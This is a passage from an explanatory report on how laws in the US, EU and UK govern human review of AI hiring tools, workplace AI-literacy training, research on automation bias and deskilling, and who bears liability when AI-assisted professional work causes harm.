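California's approach is nearly the reverse. Its rules also start on 1 January 2027, but they cover a tool only if it substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists three conditions for that involvement: the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, must review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and must have authority to make or change the decision on that basis. If a recruiter meets all three, the rules on automated decisions don't apply to the tool.

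California requires businesses to explain the tool in advance and, on request, how it processed a person's information and what it produced. They must also offer an opt-out or an appeal to someone who can overturn the decision. A hiring tool that assesses only an applicant's ability to do the job may be exempt from the opt-out or appeal requirement if it works and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The rules cover only businesses that have revenue above roughly $28 million, have data on at least 100,000 people or households, or earn most of their revenue by selling or sharing data. This excludes many small firms, whereas Colorado has no such size limit.

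New York City has regulated hiring tools since July 2023, and its law focuses more on the tool than on the person using it. An employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, or gives them high scores. The employer must publish a summary of the audit. It must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

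The city's law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors. Employers judge for themselves whether they do any of these things. When academic researchers checked 391 employers in early 2024, they found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may have broken the law, but some may have used no such tool or decided that their recruiters gave the score too little weight for the law to apply. Outsiders could not tell which.

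In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, criticised the city's enforcement of the law. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and received only two in the law's first two years. When the auditors tested the city's helpline, staff misdirected three-quarters of the calls about these tools. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Applicants who don't know that software ranked them are unlikely to complain, so a system that waits for complaints will miss most violations. Colorado could face the same difficulty, since it has only two-fifths of an employee for enforcement.

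The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed Britain's test for solely automated decisions, which are now those with "no meaningful human involvement". Companies may generally make such decisions about job applicants, but face tighter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can add detail by regulation. Guidance under the older European rules, which Britain once shared, required human involvement to be more than a token gesture and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

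### Thirty seconds per applicant

The recruiter in the running example opens each résumé, sees the score, knows roughly what it means, and is free to choose any candidate. No regulator or court has ruled on exactly these facts, so the answers below are estimates.

| Rules | Do the thirty seconds take the tool outside the rules? | What do applicants get if the rules apply? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | No | A trained overseer, notice and an explanation |
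| Colorado | Probably not | Notice, an explanation and possibly a human review |
| California | Possibly | Notice, access to information and often an opt-out or appeal |
| New York City | Only if the score carries little enough weight | Notice and a published bias audit |
| United Kingdom | Unclear | Information and a chance to contest the decision |

Colorado and California differ mainly in how they treat review time. Employers in Colorado can rebut the presumption by showing that the recruiter had the time reasonably necessary for an independent review, and thirty seconds is hardly enough to read two pages. Staney notes that companies bought these tools so that recruiters could get through applicants faster, and that Colorado now treats that speed as evidence against them. California's three conditions don't mention time. A regulator there could still decide that nobody can "analyse" a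 résumé in thirty seconds, but the employer could reasonably argue that a trained recruiter can.

The experiments suggest that Colorado is closer to the truth. Participants in the study by Wilson and colleagues mostly followed a severely biased AI even though they had an average of 48 seconds per résumé. The recruiter here has less time but more experience than those participants, who were recruited online.

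The answer changes if the recruiter opens only the top 100 résumés, because the software has then effectively made the decision for the other 200 applicants. The company might overlook this because a person still chose the 20 interviewees. California's and Britain's tests would probably both cover the tool, and in Colorado the employer would have no review of those 200 applicants to offer as evidence.

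The recruiter could make better use of the same two and a half hours by reading 30 randomly chosen résumés for five minutes each, with the scores hidden, and comparing the results with the ranking. The other 270 would get no human review, so the company should still treat the tool as covered. But the company would get some idea of how often the software ranks good candidates too low, which it probably wouldn't get from thirty-second glances at 300 scored résumés.

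### The work these laws leave out

Colorado's Act exempts spell-checkers, calculators, ordinary spreadsheets and tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. These explicit exemptions address a concern that arose when California was writing its rules. Critics there complained that an early definition could cover nearly all common business software, according to National Law Review.

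Exempting a spell-checker is clearly right, but a summary can do as much harm as a score. For example, the company's AI might reduce each interview to a paragraph and leave out that one applicant had managed a team of twelve, and the hiring manager might reject the applicant after reading it. The tool gave no score, ranking or recommendation, so the exemption probably applies, and the applicant gets no notice or explanation from the company.

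The boundary is also easy to cross by accident. If the software ends the same paragraph with "a strong candidate with some gaps", the paragraph has arguably become a recommendation, and whether the applicant has rights in Colorado could depend on that phrase.

Colorado exempts general chatbots if nobody markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and the terms of use prohibit that use. A recruiter who pastes ten résumés into a chatbot and asks for the best three intends that use, so the exemption shouldn't apply. But Barnes & Thornburg warn that recruiters may use such tools without telling their company, which then can't notify applicants.

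Most AI-assisted office work doesn't involve a decision about a particular person. If a Colorado hospital uses AI to rank applicants for a nursing job, each rejected nurse is entitled to an explanation. The rules for such decisions don't apply when a consultant uses AI to write the state's plan for how many nurses to train, even though an invented source in that plan could affect far more nurses and patients.

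## Must workers be trained to use AI, and does training help?

Companies in the EU that use AI must take steps to help their staff understand it, but the staff don't have to pass a test. US federal law puts no comparable general duty on private employers. It is unclear how much a general course on AI helps people catch its mistakes. The evidence is better for practice on realistic examples, though people must also be skilled enough in the work itself to notice errors.

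### The EU's duty to support AI literacy

Article 4 of the AI Act applies to any organisation that develops AI or uses it in its work, even a ten-person marketing agency with a chatbot. It covers staff and others, such as contractors, who use AI on the organisation's behalf. Legislators have already rewritten the article once.

| Version | What companies must do |
|---|---|
| In force from February 2025 | Take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that staff have a sufficient level of AI literacy |
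| Commission's proposal, November 2025 | No direct duty; the Commission and member states would take over the main responsibility |
| In force from 27 July 2026 | Take measures to support the development of AI literacy among staff |

The European Parliament and Europe's data protection authorities objected to releasing companies from the duty, while the Council, which represents national governments, sided with the Commission (Aholainen, *EU AI Act*, 2026). The compromise kept the duty but added that companies need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level of literacy. Parliament approved the whole package of amendments in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026).

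The original rule, which appears in Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024), required companies only to take "measures", and only to their best extent. The change was therefore smaller than it sounds in Mondaq (2026), which describes the old rule as a duty to ensure that staff were sufficiently literate. Still, a regulator could once have argued that a company's staff had not learned enough. A company now has a better defence against that argument if everyone attended a suitable course, even if some of them learned nothing.

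National market surveillance authorities enforce the Act under a framework that has applied since 2 August 2026. The Act's list of fines does not mention Article 4, so any penalty depends largely on national law. Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, guidance from a German regulator, says that companies don't need a certificate, a standard course or an AI officer, and that authorities won't routinely check training in advance. It recommends recording what the training covered, how long it lasted and who took part. It warns that poor AI literacy could count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if someone is harmed. CMS's *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act*, a law firm's note on the earlier wording of Article 4, adds that affected people might sue.

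A regulator may therefore not look at a company's training until something has gone wrong, whereas airline pilots have to repeat their training and tests to keep flying. The Act's stricter competence rule for people who oversee high-risk systems doesn't start until December 2027.

### Training rules elsewhere, and how many people have had any

The US government mostly sets AI training rules for its own staff. A 2022 law requires a training programme for officials who buy AI for federal agencies, and in 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to train and assess the people who operate AI in high-impact uses. In February 2026, the Department of Labor published a framework for teaching AI literacy, which includes evaluating AI output. The framework is voluntary for private employers.

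Other laws can fill part of the gap. Aholainen points out, for example, that Finnish employment law requires employers to make sure staff have the skills they need as working methods change. Many professions require continuing education but don't require any of it to cover AI. Florida's lawyers must take three hours of technology courses every three years, but those courses don't have to be about AI.

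In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, 39% reported having had any AI training or education, at work or elsewhere. The figure has probably risen since late 2024, and it covers everything from a university degree to a short video, so it is a poor guide to how many workers can check AI output.

Most people already know, without training, that AI makes mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports high awareness of such mistakes in a representative survey of 1,503 people in the United States. Many respondents said they checked the output, for instance against other online sources. People may overstate how often they check, though, since most AI users in the Melbourne survey admitted relying on unchecked output. Another warning will probably do little for people who already know the risk and still don't check.

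### Trained doctors and wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan tested whether doctors with AI training would be misled by bad advice. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, conventional sources or both. Half the doctors got unaltered recommendations, while the other half got recommendations in which the researchers had planted serious errors for three of the six cases.

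In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors who received unaltered AI advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Only half the cases contained errors, so the gap on those cases was presumably about 28 points. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

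This is good evidence that 20 hours of training doesn't make doctors immune to bad advice. But every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped or had no effect, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and diagnosis.

The trial also had no group working without AI, so the bad advice may account for only part of the 14-point gap. Sound advice presumably helped the doctors who received it. A doctor who recognised and ignored every planted error would still have missed that help, and could have scored lower without being misled.

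Doctors need to recognise good advice too. In an earlier trial that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4. Those with it scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions more recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from AI when they also get AI-literacy training. A trial could settle this by randomly assigning doctors to get the training or not, then giving them all a mix of right and wrong advice.

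The problem may be a general tendency to defer to confident advice rather than a poor understanding of AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice misled doctors about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. A course on how language models work wouldn't do much to change that tendency.

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases, again with planted errors in three. While they worked, half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a score and a traffic-light colour that the researchers calculated from the ratings of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest.

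That is encouraging, but planted errors may be unusually easy for other models to detect. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, models trained on similar material could make the same one and mark it green. The trial also can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic lights.

### When a briefing doesn't help

A 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group suggests that teaching workers to use an AI tool is a poor substitute for teaching them to check its work. Researchers gave several hundred consultants business tasks to do with or without GPT-4. On tasks that suited the AI, consultants who used it completed 12.2% more than those who didn't, according to *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026).

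The researchers also designed a task that looked similar but GPT-4 tended to get wrong. Consultants had to combine a company's figures with notes from interviews, and the figures alone pointed to the wrong conclusion. About 84% of those working without AI got the right answer, compared with 70% of those using GPT-4 and 60% of those who also received a briefing on how to use it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) classifies that briefing as training in prompt engineering (writing better requests).

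GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model might well solve that task. But many company courses still focus on writing prompts. Someone who learns to get more polished answers may trust them more without getting better at testing them. Even training about the risks has limits. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware law partner who had taught colleagues about AI ethics filed a brief without checking the authorities it cited.

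### Do experts get worse when they rely on AI?

A reviewer may know about hallucinations and still lack the skill to spot one. The most discussed evidence that AI can weaken such skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. It was on for some days and off for others, so the doctors still did many examinations unaided. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unaided examinations from the roughly three months before the software was introduced with those from the roughly three months after. The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients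 after. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

The drop remained after the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not fall, though these were rare. But the study was a before-and-after comparison without a similar group of doctors who never used the software, so another change that winter could explain the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged caution for a similar reason in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

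Three months also seems too short to lose a skill built over decades. The doctors may instead have grown used to waiting for the marker and looked less carefully when it was off.

A Norwegian trial fits that explanation. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using similar software. The doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 29.7% of patients before they used the software and 30.0% after the researchers removed it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' performance dropped because they were still using AI in other examinations, and that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI.

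The Norwegian results are precise enough to make a lasting drop as large as the Polish one unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller one. The Norwegian study also measured polyps by size rather than confirming adenomas in a laboratory. The less experienced doctors had about two years to improve through ordinary practice, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Several of them also did only a few examinations in the last period.

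Even if the Polish drop is real, patients could be better off overall. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If a clinic gained that much with the software on and lost 6 points with it off, its overall detection rate would rise as long as it used the software in more than about 43% of examinations. But patients examined without the software would still be worse off, and the experienced doctors in Norway gained nothing measurable from using it.

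The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has since published a curriculum on using AI safely, partly because of these uncertainties. The curriculum is recommended but not required for practising.

### Do beginners learn less?

Someone who learns a job with AI might never acquire the skill needed to check the AI's work. For an employer training junior staff, this may be a bigger worry than workers losing skills they already have.

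Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers to learn Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Everyone got written instructions and up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and a randomly chosen half could also use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. All of them then took a quiz without AI. It included questions on reading code and finding errors, the skills a person needs to review an AI's work.

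The engineers with AI averaged 50% and those without it 67%, according to Anthropic, which supported the research. The gap was widest on finding errors. Those without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and probably learned from having to solve them alone. The engineers with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so it had little commercial reason to want this result.

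Quiz scores seemed to depend a great deal on how people used the assistant. Four engineers who let it write everything averaged 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, nearly as much as the group without AI, and were still fairly quick. However, the engineers chose their own approach, and those who wanted to understand the code might have scored well anyway. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone would remember a month later.

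Other trials have found conflicting results on whether AI helps or harms learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that students who studied with an AI assistant did better on a later test taken without it. The benefit was about a quarter of what other students gained from studying without AI, and a smaller benefit remained a week later. Students with AI access were more likely to break the rules on the first test, which may have inflated their scores.

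*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares this with trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants, in which AI improved people's immediate results but made them worse when they later worked alone. The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because Contractor and Reyes found the gains mainly among students who asked for explanations, while Liu and colleagues found the harm mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. A firm could reasonably tell trainees to attempt a task first and then ask the AI to explain it rather than finish it. This would slow trainees down somewhat, and no trial discussed here has randomly assigned people to work one way or the other.

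### Which kinds of training have evidence behind them?

Short, specific practice has the most direct support, though the best example involves images instead of office documents. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues asked 32 US government analysts to judge whether images were real or AI-generated. An expert then spent 30 minutes showing them 57 examples and pointing out signs such as impossible hands, garbled lettering and inconsistent shadows. The analysts' accuracy rose from 72% to about 81%.

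Most of the improvement came from real images, which the analysts had too often taken for fakes. The researchers swapped the two sets of images between groups, so one set being easier can't explain the gain. But everyone received the training, so some of the gain could have come from practice. The test came immediately after the training, which relied on signs that newer image generators may no longer leave.

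Telling people what to look for doesn't seem to be enough. Kamali and colleagues cite an experiment in which a written checklist of visual clues, without examples or feedback, produced no significant improvement, and a Facebook campaign of tips for spotting false news, which helped Americans at first but wore off. A company could probably satisfy much of Article 4 by emailing its staff a list of AI's common mistakes, with little effect.

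Training can also make people too suspicious. In one experiment that Kamali and colleagues describe, people became almost 20 percentage points better at recognising fake faces but 5 points worse at recognising real ones. Where errors are rare, changes like these would add more false alarms than correct catches. If 10 of an office's 1,000 documents had errors, reviewers would catch two more errors but wrongly reject about 50 more sound documents. A course therefore needs to include both correct and incorrect work, and measure how people do on each.

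The improvement between rounds in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests that feedback on people's own misses may also help. A classroom study of 116 pupils, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), found that a brief workshop improved how pupils managed their use of a chatbot. The school timetable determined which classes took part, so the classes may have differed from the start.

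Equivalent training for lawyers might use twenty citations, including a few that are invented and a few to real cases that don't support the argument. Each lawyer would try to pick out the bad ones, see what they missed and try another set some months later. This seems likely to work better than a lecture on hallucinations, but it needs testing on people doing their ordinary jobs. The amended Article 4 requires the European Commission to publish practical examples of how companies can comply. The Commission could start with courses where someone has measured whether people catch more errors afterwards.

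## Who pays when AI-assisted work causes harm?

The firm that sold the work, or its insurer, usually pays for a harmful error in it. The company that made the AI usually pays little or nothing, because its contract leaves the risk with the customer. If the firm took reasonable care, or has no money, the client may have to bear the loss.

Suppose a tax adviser at an English firm asks an AI assistant to draft a letter telling a client the deadline for claiming a £200,000 refund. The draft gives a date that is a year too late. The adviser doesn't check the date, a partner signs the letter, and the client claims after the real deadline and gets nothing.

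### What a careful adviser would have checked

The client can sue the firm for breach of contract, because a firm that sells advice normally has to use reasonable skill and care. She can also sue for negligence, which doesn't depend on a contract. She would have to show that the firm owed her a duty of care and fell below the legal standard, and that this caused her a foreseeable loss.

English courts have decided very few cases about AI errors. The fullest guidance is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues), a statement published by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce in July 2026. It concludes that existing law can deal with most harms from AI. The taskforce brings together judges, lawyers and industry experts to explain how English law applies to new technology. Its statements don't bind courts, but judges have adopted earlier ones.

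Legal Futures' *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing to use AI* reports the taskforce's view that professionals who don't oversee an AI system's output are likely to be negligent. They should also make sure the system has been tested enough for the task, look into an untested provider before relying on it, and be able to tell clients in broad terms how the AI works.

The amount of checking required depends on what competent members of the profession do. Under the 1957 ruling *Bolam*, professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their peers accepts as proper. A later ruling, *Bolitho*, added that the peers' opinion must withstand logical analysis, as Legal Futures' *The evolving standard* explains. It wouldn't help the tax adviser much that many workers admit relying on unchecked AI output. Peers don't necessarily accept a practice as proper because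 it is common, and it would be hard to find a respected adviser who defends copying a deadline with £200,000 at stake without looking it up.

According to Burges Salmon's *Professional conduct and AI*, the High Court's judgment in *Ayinde* requires lawyers to check AI research against authoritative sources before they use it, whether in court or to advise clients. A court would probably expect something similar of a tax adviser.

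The client must also prove that the wrong date caused her loss. If she would have missed the real deadline anyway, the firm owes her nothing for that loss. Her own carelessness could also reduce her damages. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) cites the taskforce's example of a driver who follows an AI's route despite knowing about serious hazards that another route would avoid. A client who ignored the correct deadline after receiving it from the tax office might be in a similar position.

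Sometimes a reasonable check would not have caught the error. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting of the taskforce's statement, told the Law Gazette that consultation respondents had raised this as a possible "liability gap", in which AI causes harm even though using it was reasonable. If nobody was careless, a negligence claim fails and the client bears the whole loss.

### Could it be negligent not to use AI?

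The taskforce thinks a professional can be liable for not using AI if a competent professional in the same position would have used it. Its example is a solicitor who has to review a huge number of documents for a lawsuit and never tells the client that AI-assisted tools could help.

For now, *Bolam* should protect professionals who avoid AI, as long as a responsible body of their peers also works without it. That protection will weaken as more professionals adopt AI. For instance, a second AI system could check every date in the tax firm's letters against official guidance for a few pence each. If most firms did this, skipping the check might become negligent, even for an adviser who wrote the letter without AI.

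A firm can be careless by ignoring a useful AI tool or by trusting its output without checking it. Avoiding one mistake need not mean making the other, but doctors may find the balance harder, because overruling an AI that diagnoses difficult cases better than they do could also look careless.

### The adviser, the partner and the firm

The client would normally sue the firm rather than the adviser, because the firm has more money and probably has insurance. Under vicarious liability, an employer is responsible for wrongs its employees commit in their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The adviser's use of AI doesn't change this.

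However, as Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does, because it is not a legal person. So if a firm replaces an adviser with an AI agent, a client could, oddly, have more to prove after the same mistake. If a careless adviser sends the wrong tax deadline, the firm is liable however well it trained that person, but if an agent sends it, the client has to show that someone at the firm was careless, perhaps by letting the agent give tax advice without review. That shouldn't be difficult today, but it may become so if agents grow more reliable and firms routinely send their work unread.

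Non-delegable duties fill part of this gap. A hospital that owes patients safe treatment is likely to be liable if an AI system harms them, even if using the system was reasonable, and it can't avoid liability by blaming the developer. Employers have a similar duty to give their staff a safe system of work. It is less clear whether a financial advice firm owes its clients such a strict duty.

After paying the client, the firm may want to punish the adviser, but its options depend mostly on ordinary employment law. Most American employers can dismiss someone over a single mistake, unless the real reason is illegal, such as discrimination. A British employer generally needs a fair reason and a fair procedure once an employee qualifies for protection against unfair dismissal. A tribunal would probably ask whether the firm had a clear rule about checking AI output and enforced it before anything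 went wrong. English law also lets an employer recover damages from a careless employee in principle, as the House of Lords held in 1956 in *Lister v Romford Ice*, but employers rarely try.

Dismissal is easiest to justify when someone secretly used a banned tool or lied about an error. It is harder to justify when an adviser had five minutes per letter and everyone else on the team also skipped the check, because a replacement would work under the same time limit.

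### Air Canada and its chatbot

A company can also be liable when no employee was involved in the error. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back for C$1,630.36 and applied within the 90 days, but could not get the reduced fare.

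Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the reduced fare.

The ruling is famous but has limited weight as a precedent, because other courts don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal and the airline failed to produce the contract terms it relied on. Moffatt used the airline's chatbot a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot was probably a simpler kind of program, but the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology. An English court would probably reach the same result if a company had presented its chatbot as speaking for the company, though none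 has yet decided whether an AI system can make a statement on someone's behalf.

The tax firm couldn't argue, as Moffatt did, that it was reasonable to trust the chatbot, because clients pay an adviser to know whether the information is right. Moffatt was a customer, and customers may rely on what a company tells them about its own fares.

### Why the AI provider usually escapes

The firm might try to recover the £200,000 from the company that made the AI, but its contract will probably prevent this. As with the consultant's report, the customer is responsible for the output under OpenAI's business agreement. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, describe its financial tools as informational and add: "You remain responsible for decisions made using Financial Services."

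Users are also responsible for what OpenAI's agents do for them. They must provide suitable oversight, which includes "setting clear instructions and appropriate limits and reviewing actions and communications". If an agent emailed the wrong deadline to the client and nobody at the firm had checked the message, OpenAI could argue that the firm had failed to provide that oversight.

OpenAI offers business customers an indemnity, a promise to cover legal claims against them, but only for claims that the AI's output infringes someone's intellectual property, such as a copyright. It wouldn't cover a claim against the firm over a wrong tax deadline. It also doesn't apply if the customer modified the output or ignored OpenAI's citation or safety features, among other exceptions.

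Providers also limit how much they will pay if they are at fault. Anthropic caps a business customer's claim at the fees it paid in the previous 12 months and excludes losses such as lost profits, according to ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms. The cap does not apply to Anthropic's indemnities. If the tax firm paid £6,000 a year, the cap would limit its claim to £6,000, or 3% of the client's loss. For personal ChatGPT accounts, the limit is 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is more, according to ConductAtlas' summary, *Limitation of Liability*. An adviser who used a $20-a-month account for the letter could recover at most $240.

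These terms don't bind the client, who never agreed to them. She could sue the provider for negligence, but Whittaker writes that the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to be liable for uses it couldn't foresee. English courts are also reluctant to make strangers pay for purely financial losses. She would have a better chance if the firm had used a product built for tax advice, because its maker could easily foresee the harm a wrong deadline would cause. According to Pinsent Masons, the taskforce also thinks a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input.

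Providers have a reasonable argument for leaving most of the risk with their customers. The same model writes birthday poems and tax letters, and the provider usually can't tell how much money depends on a particular answer. An adviser who uses the model knows the stakes and charges clients for getting the answer right. The argument is weaker when one flaw affects many customers, because the provider could have fixed it once for all of them. If a faulty update cost 1,000 firms £5,000 each, the total harm would be £5 million, but few of those firms would think it worth suing.

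Firms with enough bargaining power can negotiate better contract terms, and the law overrides a few terms. For example, from January 2027 Colorado will void terms that indemnify a company for its own discrimination involving certain AI tools, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026).

### Laws that make it harder to escape

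Since 1 January 2026, defendants in California who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (California Legislature, *Assembly Bill No. 316*, 2025). If the tax firm were in California, neither it nor the AI's developer could argue that the assistant acted by itself.

The change is small, though. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, defendants can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm or that something else caused it. The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as "narrow but targeted". It doesn't require anyone who took reasonable care to pay, and it doesn't cancel the liability caps in providers' contracts. Air Canada's argument was close to the one California now bars, and it failed without such a law.

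The EU has gone further, but only for some kinds of harm. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and an AI provider as a manufacturer. A person who suffers harm must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes this too difficult, the court must presume the defect or the causal link once the person shows it is likely. The company can then try to disprove it.

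Providers can't use a contract to exclude this liability to the injured person. According to the EU directive's introductory notes, warnings don't make a defective product safe, so telling users that AI makes mistakes would not be a complete defence. Providers also can't pay the victim less because someone else made a mistake. If defective hospital software recommends a dangerous dose and a tired doctor approves it, the patient could claim full compensation from the software's maker, even though the doctor should have noticed the error.

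The tax client would get nothing under these rules, because they exclude purely financial loss. The table assumes that the software is defective and caused the harm.

| Harm | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Medical software injures a patient | Yes |
| An agent deletes someone's family photos | Yes, unless they can restore them for free |
| An agent deletes a firm's client files | No, because the data are for professional use |
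| A client misses a tax deadline | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A biased tool rejects a job applicant | No, because discrimination alone doesn't count |

The directive also excludes information, though it covers the software that handles it. If a chatbot tells someone to take a dangerous dose of a drug, the provider may argue that the program worked and only the information was wrong. That distinction makes sense for an e-book but is much harder to apply to software whose purpose is to produce answers.

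Most errors in office work cause financial loss rather than injury or property damage, so claims will still depend mainly on contracts and negligence. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove, but it later withdrew the proposal, so clients in the EU have to rely on national rules. Britain's strict liability rules for defective products don't cover pure software, though the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review them.

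### Will the insurer pay?

Advisers buy professional indemnity insurance, known in the United States as errors and omissions insurance, for claims like the tax client's. Many older policies don't mention AI, so they may cover its errors by default. Insurers once covered cyberattacks unintentionally too, until they added exclusions and began selling separate cyber policies. The law firm Fenwick thinks coverage for AI is changing in a similar way.

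In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three of them, which remove coverage from general liability policies for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation when these are linked to generative AI. They would not affect a professional indemnity claim over a missed tax deadline.

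In 2025, the insurer Berkley introduced an exclusion for several kinds of policy, including errors and omissions. It is more worrying for advisers because it rules out claims over creating content with AI and even over failing to notice that someone else did. A consultant who unknowingly passed on a subcontractor's AI-written research could therefore lose cover.

Nobody seems to know how many insurers use these exclusions. As of July 2026, someone at Verisk, which owns the Insurance Services Office, who had helped write the standard wording couldn't give a figure. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers would charge more for the risk instead. Testudo, a startup backed by Lloyd's of London, aims to sell AI cover and help companies reduce their risks, according to Ross (2026).

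Lawsuits give insurers some reason for caution. *Insurance Journal* cites a study that found almost eleven times as many AI-related lawsuits in 2025 as in 2021. However, McMullin says most of these lawsuits have concerned matters like intellectual property, privacy and discrimination, not bad professional advice. An absolute exclusion also becomes less practical as AI spreads. If nearly every letter involves AI, a policy that excludes AI would cover very little, and few advisers would want to buy it.

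The table shows who bears the £200,000 in the example. It assumes that the firm pays the first £10,000 of any insured claim and that its contract with the client has no liability cap. It leaves out legal costs.

| Situation | Client | Firm | Insurer | AI provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm was careless and has cover | £0 | £10,000 | £190,000 | £0 |
| The firm was careless and its policy excludes AI | £0 | £200,000 | £0 | £0 |
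| The same, but the firm has only £50,000 | £150,000 | £50,000 | £0 | £0 |
| The firm took reasonable care | £200,000 | £0 | £0 | £0 |

An AI exclusion can therefore hurt clients as well as firms. A client with a lot at stake could reasonably ask whether her adviser's insurance policy has one.

Insurers could also push firms to check their work. Htin argues that because insurers see claims from many firms, they can spot recurring failures and charge less to firms that take precautions. An insurer might ask the tax firm which AI tools it uses, who checks deadlines and whether it keeps a record. So far, the public evidence that insurers exclude AI from coverage is better than the evidence that they set conditions like these. Asking these questions would be more useful, because an exclusion doesn't help the firm catch a wrong date.

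### Does the blame fall on the right person?

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) is about who gets the blame rather than who pays. An operator who takes the blame for an automated system's failure is like a car's crumple zone, but protects the technology instead of the driver.

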